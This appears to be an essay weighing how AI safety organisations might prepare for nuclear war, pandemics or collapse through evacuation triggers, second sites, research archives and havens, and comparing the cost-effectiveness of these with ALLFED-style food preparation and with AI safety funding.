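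An evacuation trigger has to be rare enough that people will still act on it. In a 2022 guide, Adamson suggests three triggers: threats from the leaders of nuclear countries, conventional war between nuclear powers, and a coup or government collapse in a nuclear country. A Berkeley group that applied these strictly could have left when Vladimir Putin made nuclear threats in September 2022, when Wagner mercenaries marched on Moscow in June 2023, and when India and Pakistan fought in May 2025. The 20 researchers in the example would have lost about 2.5 research-years to three evacuations in under three years, and many of them would probably have stayed at home for the third.

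The use of a nuclear weapon in war is a much clearer trigger. It has not happened since 1945, so nobody can test how much time it would leave to get away. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that only a handful of crises since then have made nuclear use even remotely plausible. The Second World War is also a poor guide, because Japan did not know the weapons existed and so could not have given in to a threat to use them. A group might use two triggers, sending people who can work anywhere at an earlier sign and everyone else when a weapon is used. Fewer people would then lose work to false alarms, and some would already be at the destination.

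No trigger helps if war comes without warning. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported American missiles, and the officer on duty correctly judged it a false alarm. If the Soviet leadership had believed the report and launched, San Francisco would have had about half an hour before the missiles arrived. If one nuclear war in three began like that, even a perfect evacuation plan could prevent only two-thirds of the deaths. Scoblic thought that conventional fighting would almost certainly come first, which would make the share of wars without warning much smaller, but nobody can check this judgement. A group that considers accidental war the main danger has the strongest reason of any group to move for good.

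Pandemics give more notice, but borders can close before the danger looks serious. New Zealand closed its border in 2020, about 11 weeks after China first reported a cluster of pneumonia cases. For the first several of those weeks, most people outside China saw little reason to disrupt their lives. A group that wanted to wait out a pandemic there would have to leave on evidence that many of its staff would find unconvincing.

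### Bletchley Park as a second site

Britain's codebreakers are one of the best examples of a research organisation that prepared a second site before a war. In 1938, Hugh Sinclair, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, bought Bletchley Park, a country house about 75 kilometres from London, because he expected German bombers to attack the capital. The house was beside a railway junction with trains to London, Oxford and Cambridge, and close to major telephone cables.

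Staff of Britain's codebreaking school first moved to Bletchley Park in September 1938, when war over Czechoslovakia seemed close. They returned to London after the Munich agreement, but the move served as a rehearsal. They came back in August 1939, less than three weeks before Britain declared war. By then, the head of the school had drawn up a list of academics who would join in an emergency and had trained some of them. One was the mathematician Alan Turing, who reported for work the day after the declaration. By January 1945, nearly 9,000 people worked at Bletchley and its outstations.

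An AI safety group could copy much of this cheaply. Sinclair's site was far enough from the likely target but close enough for staff to keep in touch with London and bring in new people. The codebreakers also kept some of their machines at other sites, so that one air raid could not destroy them all. They knew where to go in 1939 because they had already been there. A group could work from its second site for a week each year, which would show whether the internet is fast enough, who has the passwords, and which staff cannot get there.

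The comparison with Bletchley Park has limits. Bletchley is famous because it succeeded, and organisations whose second sites failed have attracted less attention. Its codebreakers worked for a government that badly wanted their results and could pay for them throughout the war, whereas an AI safety group might find that nobody wanted its results until long after the catastrophe. A modern nuclear war could also do far more damage to the surrounding country than German bombing did, and a house 75 kilometres from San Francisco would depend on a region that had just lost its main city.

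### What American agencies must prepare

A 2017 directive required each United States federal agency to identify its essential functions and be able to resume them at another location within 12 hours in an emergency. The agency then had to keep them going for up to 30 days, or until normal work resumed. Agencies also had to name successors for their leaders, give those successors legal authority in advance, protect essential records, and practise the arrangements every year.

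Few AI safety groups need to be back at work within 12 hours. An evaluation or a proof can wait two weeks, unless the group is testing a model that a company is about to release. But the list of preparations is useful for an organisation of any size. A group of 20 might need a few days to decide who can sign for the bank account if the director dies, put that in writing, and make sure that at least one of those people lives in another region.

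The rules also cover what officials call devolution, in which staff elsewhere take over an agency's work because its usual staff cannot do it. A small group may have no staff elsewhere, but it could make an agreement with another organisation. A group in Berkeley and one in Montreal, for instance, could hold copies of each other's data and agree which projects the survivors would continue. They would need to settle confidentiality and money in advance. Such an agreement would cost much less than a branch office and would protect the research even if the organisation that began it disappeared.

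A branch office is an inefficient way to save lives. Suppose five of the 20 researchers in the example work in another city, and dividing the group lowers everyone's output by 3%. Over five years, the split would lose three research-years and save about 0.13. The return is worse than for a permanent move because only a quarter of the staff are out of danger.

The main purpose of a second site is to help the organisation survive, and earthquakes are a better reason to have one than war. Over five years, the Hayward Fault has about a 6% chance of a major earthquake, while San Francisco would have roughly a 0.4% chance of a nuclear strike if the risk stayed at its March 2022 level. Santa Rosa would be a bad choice because the fault that runs through it joins the Hayward Fault. An organisation already has most of this protection if it has a second office that is in a different region and can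 work alone.

### Archives

*Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe*, a 2022 LessWrong proposal, is the only detailed public plan for keeping alignment research alive after a collapse. It proposes havens and an archive. The archive would consist of document kits, and people around the world would receive small grants to hide them in secure places. Some kits would hold only research from before the collapse, while others would include the means to add new work for a long time.

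The author compared several ways of storing the research:

| Medium | Claimed lifetime | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Over 500 years in good conditions | Depends on the paper, ink and humidity |
| CDs | About 50 years | May decay before anyone can build a new player |
| DOTS, a very stable tape | 200 to over 2,000 years | May not be on sale |
| Arctic World Archive, a commercial vault in Norway | Over 1,000 years | Hard to reach |
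| Microsoft's Project Silica, which stores data in glass | Over 10,000 years | Readers need advanced technology |

The longest lifetimes are extrapolations, since none of these newer media has existed for a century. The author recommended a mixture. Commenters suggested engraving the text on metal, but one pointed out that cheap metal corrodes and people melt down expensive metal. Even stainless steel can lose its lettering, because a millimetre of corrosion would hardly weaken a beam but would erase letters a tenth of a millimetre deep. The longest open-air test of stainless steel this commenter could find had lasted ten years.

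In a separate discussion, two participants disagreed about whether ordinary digital copies would last. One argued that if power grids were down for years, almost all the copies that nobody looked after would eventually decay. Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which leaks away within a few years without power. Old hard drives may need a specialist to restart them, and data centres need cooling and constant maintenance.

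The other participant accepted this about any single device but thought this left out the main advantage of digital storage. Copying a few gigabytes of papers is almost free, so the files can outlive every device that holds them. They would disappear only if society lost the ability to make new storage for longer than the old devices lasted.

Whether digital copies would be enough depends on the catastrophe. After an interruption of 10 or 20 years with some industry left, somebody would very probably still have a working laptop with the papers on it. After a century without electronics, paper would be much safer. Survivors would also have to care enough to copy the papers, and those with only a few working drives might prefer to save medical textbooks.

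Printing research on paper is cheap enough that a group need not choose only one of these options. Ten thousand 20-page papers, printed on both sides, would fill 100,000 sheets, weigh about half a tonne, and cost perhaps $6,000 at three cents a page. The thousand most important would cost about $600 and fit in the back of a car. Selecting those papers and writing an introduction for readers who have never seen a computer would probably take more money and effort than printing them.

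The archive half of the plan made some progress, though for other purposes. The plan's author hoped to store a collection of alignment research that volunteers were already assembling to train language models. Researchers released the collection in 2022, and other volunteers later extended it to help a chatbot answer questions about AI safety. Anyone can now download much of the material for a kit, but no public record shows that any kits have reached hiding places.

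In 2020, GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's open-source software, deposited a snapshot of its public code in a vault called the Arctic World Archive. The snapshot includes popular programs for training neural networks. If later developers recovered only this snapshot, they would have a good start on capabilities research but very little of the alignment research done since 2020.

### Havens

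The other, much more ambitious half of the 2022 plan was to draw up a list of researchers to evacuate, give each of them instructions for reaching a haven, and ideally have a driver take them there. Some people, including some who could produce food, would have to live in the haven before the catastrophe. The haven would need land where farming or fishing could yield a surplus, and it would have to be far from large populations but still within reach of the hubs.

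There is no public evidence that anyone built such a haven. This is weaker evidence than usual that none exists, because the author thought attention would harm the project and warned readers not to expect updates even if it was going well. The author offered some initial money but said anything substantial would need major funders. If a secret haven exists, it can help only the people who know about it, and most alignment researchers presumably don't.

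The cost of a haven would be a serious obstacle. Suppose a haven for 30 people needed $1 million a year for land, supplies, maintenance and the residents who ran it. At today's $200,000 a year per researcher, that money would pay for five researchers, or 25 research-years over five years. The permanent move in the worked example used up 7.5 research-years. A haven could still be the better choice for somebody who expected a complete collapse, because it is the only one of these responses that would feed researchers after the surrounding economy failed. But to justify the expense, it would have to make a very large difference to what they could do.

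Choosing who gets in would be difficult too. The author hoped to rank researchers with a score based on whose work others in the field valued, if such a score existed in time. Such a score could easily favour well-known people over those with the most useful skills, and it would not settle whether researchers could bring their partners, children and parents. The author recognised that a haven would fail if it admitted too many people, and wanted strict rules agreed beforehand. Enforcing those rules against hungry neighbours would be harder, and the author does not explain how residents would do it.

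One commenter worried that press coverage of such a plan could put off recruits and allies. In films, a privileged group that escapes to a refuge while everyone else dies is usually the villain. The author hoped people would distinguish rich people saving themselves from researchers trying to protect humanity's future. That seems optimistic, especially as some of the researchers would also be rich.

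People would also need a reason to live in a haven during the years when nothing happened. A commenter on the New Zealand guide described a survival consultant who used to advise wealthy Americans to move to thinly populated parts of the country. Many of them told him they had run out of money after a few years because they couldn't earn a living there. He now suggests that one member of the family learn to fly a plane, so that the family can stay near their jobs until the first serious signs of war.

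## Would the same effort do more good if spent on protecting everyone?

The money for an expensive plan would quite possibly do more good if spent on protecting everyone. A haven for 30 researchers might cost $1 million a year, more than twice the yearly shortfall that the main charity working on food after a global catastrophe reported in late 2025. An archive or an evacuation plan is so cheap that giving it up would hardly help anyone else. Some people also object that saving a chosen few is unfair, or at least looks unfair, and that objection applies to cheap plans too.

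### Where else the money could go

A small organisation would add little by spending its money on preventing the catastrophe instead. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that the world already spends billions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war. Protecting just the American power grid from solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost about $20 billion.

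It is much cheaper to plan how people would eat if the grid failed anyway. David Denkenberger co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) in 2017 to work on this and on feeding people if soot or volcanic ash blocked the sun. Its staff and volunteers study emergency foods, test simple equipment and advise governments. In its annual review, ALLFED (2025) lists a study that found moving hardy crops to new areas could roughly double world food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter. Another study showed how to turn a household oven into a wood-burning stove.

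The proposal for havens and archives also recommended supporting the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* says that it is obviously best for as many people as possible to survive, but that protecting alignment researchers might be an especially cost-effective addition.

### Comparing preparation with AI safety research

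Denkenberger and colleagues asked whether a donor would do more good by preparing for a loss of electricity and industry or by adding to the $3 billion they expected others to spend on AI safety. They did not consider relocating researchers, but their method gives a way to compare relocation with the alternatives.

The preparations would cost roughly $30 million to $50 million. About $5 million would buy ten powerful shortwave radio stations and 4,000 receivers, all with backup power. The receivers would be placed so that 80% of the world's people lived within a day's walk of one. The rest of the money would pay for government plans and for tested instructions on getting clean water, making farm tools and harnessing animals to cars.

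The benefit is the share of humanity's long-term future that these preparations would save. In simplified form, it is

*chance of the disaster per year × years the preparations last × share of the future lost × share of that loss prevented*

Denkenberger supplied most inputs for one version of the model and took others from a poll at an effective altruism conference. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, supplied his own inputs for the other. These are the averages for a near-total loss of industry worldwide:

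| Input | Denkenberger and the poll | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Years the preparations last | 25 | 20 |
| Share of the long-term future lost | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 40% | 3% |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million |

Multiplying the first four rows gives a benefit of about 0.5% of the future with Denkenberger's inputs and 0.004% with Sandberg's. The full model replaces each single number with a range and draws 32,000 combinations from those ranges. It also includes smaller disasters that disable a tenth of the world's industry.

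The results depend on how much money donors have already spent. The model assumes that the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to that total, so the dollar after the first $100,000 does 300 times as much good as the dollar after the first $30 million. The table gives the average benefit of preparation as a multiple of the benefit of AI safety research, followed by the probability that preparation is the better use of the money.

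| Money spent on preparation | Denkenberger and the poll | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Next dollar, after about $100,000 | 5,000 times; over 99% | 20 times; 99% |
| Average over the whole programme | 100 times; 95% | 0.2 times; 76% |
| Last dollar of the programme | 20 times; 88% | 0.05 times; 50% |

In Sandberg's middle result, preparation does a fifth as much good as AI safety on average but is still more likely to be the better choice. Both can be true because the estimate for AI safety includes a small chance of an enormous benefit, which raises its average without making it likely to do more good than preparation.

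### How far to trust the comparison

The two versions' estimates of the average benefit of preparation differ by a factor of about 300, mostly because of guesses that nobody can check. The conference poll is the weakest input. Attendees answered after hearing a presentation on the subject, and chose from wide bands such as 1% to 10% or 10% to 100%. When asked what share of the future an unprepared world would lose, half chose the top band, which the model counts as 30%.

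Whether the preparations would work is just as uncertain. At a 2018 workshop in London, Denkenberger asked small groups to imagine an electromagnetic pulse over the eastern United States, first with no preparation and then with $30 million spent on it beforehand. One group calculated that this was about ten pence per American, and suggested training farmers who could teach others. Another doubted that people would follow the instructions, and thought many people in cities might die before food reached them. Sandberg's 3% seems easier to defend than the poll's 40%.

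Denkenberger and colleagues tested their conclusion by setting inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges. AI safety did better on average only after they changed seven inputs at once in Denkenberger's version or four in Sandberg's. But the test covers only the next dollar at a time when almost nobody had spent anything. If donors have since spent $3 million on preparing for the loss of industry, the next dollar does a thirtieth as much good, and Sandberg's estimate of its value relative to AI safety spending falls from 20 times to about 0.7 times.

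They also did not test the assumptions behind the AI safety estimate, which they adapted from an earlier project, and they assumed that the preparations would stay useful for 20 to 25 years. If dangerous AI is two years away, only about a tenth of that benefit comes before it, and AI safety work may be more urgent than the model allows. Denkenberger (2025) responded to this concern in *ALLFED emergency appeal*. He argued that preparation can still compete with AI safety even if AI arrives soon, because AI could itself cause such disasters, for example through cyberattacks on power grids. He also thought AI safety should get more money in total.

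Two of the four researchers worked at ALLFED, so the group is not neutral. Sandberg did not work there, and his less favourable version is the better guide. It supports spending a few million dollars on preparation, but gives little reason to think that spending the whole $50 million would do more good than AI safety research.

### A haven on the same scale

A haven's benefit can be put in the same units. In an earlier illustration, preparations to save a line of research lowered the risk of losing humanity's future by about 1 in 22,000, or 45 millionths. The illustration assumed a 5% chance of catastrophe before advanced AI, which implies that advanced AI is about 20 years away. A haven would cost about $20 million over that time, so each $1 million would save about 2.3 millionths of the future. If the surviving research made only a hundredth of the difference assumed there to the later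 attempt at AI, each $1 million would save about 0.02 millionths.

For each $1 million, Denkenberger and colleagues' range for AI safety is 0.008 to 5 millionths, and Sandberg's range for preparation is 0.1 to 8 millionths. Both haven figures fall within the range for AI safety, so this comparison cannot show that a haven is a waste of money, but it does show that the case for a haven depends almost entirely on how useful the saved research would be.

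The lives a haven would save could not justify its cost. If a catastrophe had a 5% chance of happening and would otherwise kill all 30 residents, the haven would save 1.5 lives on average, at about $13 million each. Denkenberger and colleagues cite estimates of $900 to $7,000 per life saved for global health charities.

Preparing to protect everyone would also help the researchers. A haven is less likely to have to defend its food if its neighbours can feed themselves, and a society that keeps its farms and local governments is more likely to support research again. But food plans would not save anyone who was in San Francisco when a bomb hit it, so they cannot replace an evacuation plan.

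### ALLFED's loss of funding

Money has been moving from this kind of preparation to AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a group of donors concerned with humanity's long-term future, provided most of ALLFED's income for years. At the end of 2024 ALLFED learned that it would get far less, because the fund was concentrating on AI safety. Denkenberger appealed for $800,000 in 2025 and reported that Open Philanthropy had never given ALLFED a grant. ALLFED cut its staff that June.

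By November, ALLFED (2025) had halved its team and programmes. It needed about $400,000 more than it expected from major funders to keep its core team and main projects going for a year. It also gave costs for individual projects, including $80,000 for research on surviving a nuclear war that destroyed as much infrastructure as possible, and $30,000 for student work on using cars to supply emergency power. ALLFED seems to have published no newer figure for 2026.

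These sums are small compared with the cost of relocation. In the earlier example, a group of 50 spent $2.4 million on moving expenses, recruitment and fees, enough to fill ALLFED's funding gap for six years. But a group that cancelled its move would probably keep the money for its own research, as its donors would expect. So for most AI safety organisations, the realistic alternative to relocation is more AI safety work now. The trade-off is much more direct for a donor choosing between funding a haven and funding ALLFED.

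When a researcher pays for a private precaution, such as an emergency plane ticket, she takes nothing from ALLFED, except perhaps a donation she would otherwise have made.

### The objection that a haven is an ark

The commenter who compared the haven proposal to a film villain's escape plan was referring to *Don't Look Up*, in which the president offers scientists places on a secret spaceship as a comet approaches. The film treats their refusal as heroic, although it means they will die. The commenter feared that a haven would make effective altruists look like a cult. They considered this a minor concern next to human extinction, but advised the author to consult public relations experts outside the community.

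The proposal's author replied that the researchers would be working for everyone's future. Another participant argued that after a catastrophe most critics would be dead or hypocrites who had taken similar steps.

That second reply misses the commenter's point. The movement's reputation would suffer before any catastrophe, and even if none happened. An organisation that needs governments and the public to trust its warnings about AI would be hurt more than most. The author's reply is better, but it depends on outsiders believing that the research matters, and many don't.

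A plan could be unfair even if nobody heard about it, so unfairness is a separate problem from bad publicity. Giving some people priority can be fair. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many countries vaccinated health workers early, partly because they would keep other people alive. Most people could see the benefit, and public authorities set the rules. With alignment research, the benefit might come decades later or not at all, and the people deciding who was essential would mostly be choosing their friends and colleagues.

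### Who would draw up the list

The haven proposal invited researchers to send the author their location if they wanted a place. This favours people who read LessWrong and are comfortable asking to be saved. The author hoped to rank them with a score called Alignment EigenKarma. Scores of this kind give more weight to endorsements from people who already have high scores. They can identify researchers whom experts respect and the public has never heard of, but they also reproduce the experts' blind spots. Someone in Seoul with a promising idea and few contacts in Berkeley would probably rank low.

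A group could choose people better by listing the work it wanted to continue before it named anyone. It might need two people who understood each line of research, someone who could teach newcomers, a doctor and several people who could grow food. Outsiders could then check the choices. Partners and children would take many of the places. In a haven for 30, eight researchers in families of three would fill 24.

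An organisation's evacuation plan avoids most of this difficulty if it covers all staff, including the receptionist. It would still leave out neighbours, but few people think it unfair when employers look after their own staff in ordinary emergencies.

### What secrecy would do to trust

The haven proposal's author did not expect to publicise any progress. A haven whose location is public might attract more people than it could feed. But secrecy prevents donors from checking how the builders spend money and researchers from knowing whether they have a place. If the haven became known anyway, the secrecy would look like evidence of guilt.

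Governments have had this problem. In 1963, British peace activists discovered a secret bunker from which officials were to govern part of the country after a nuclear war, and handed out pamphlets about it on a protest march. The American government kept a bunker for Congress under a hotel in West Virginia for about 30 years, until the Washington Post revealed it in 1992. The government then closed it, because its safety had depended on its location staying secret.

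A builder could publish the haven's purpose, costs and admission rules while keeping the address and the names private. That would invite criticism earlier, but critics would have less to expose later.

### How governments justify protecting officials

Governments justify protecting officials in their continuity plans by the work those officials do. After an attack, somebody has to command the armed forces, distribute food and decide when to surrender or negotiate, and survivors need to know who has the legal authority to do these things. The protection comes with the office, so a minister who loses her job is no longer entitled to a place in the bunker.

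Part of this argument applies to an AI safety group if it protects functions rather than favoured people, but the rest doesn't, because nobody elected its researchers and survivors would not need their work in the first months. Even for governments, the argument is more convincing when the public is protected too. Switzerland, for example, has required shelter places for its residents since the 1960s and has roughly enough for everyone.

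### Why people talked about leaving instead of helping

A commenter complained in 2022 that effective altruists were planning their own escape from nuclear war instead of helping other people, and saw a parallel with Covid-19. They had recognised the danger of Covid early, but the commenter thought they had little influence on policy, partly because they put so much effort into not catching the disease themselves.

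Another participant replied that outsiders have little influence on nuclear policy, which is a fair reason for an AI researcher not to try to change Russian or American strategy. The commenter answered that they had also meant reducing the harm if war came, and the other participant conceded the point.

AI safety organisations can do quite a lot to protect other people. A Berkeley group that has worked out which roads to avoid, how to store water and when to leave could share its plan with the other tenants in its building at almost no cost. It could also ask city officials how they would provide shelter and food. A group with $80,000 to spare could pay for ALLFED's study of survival after a nuclear war, which would be useful to many people beyond its own staff.
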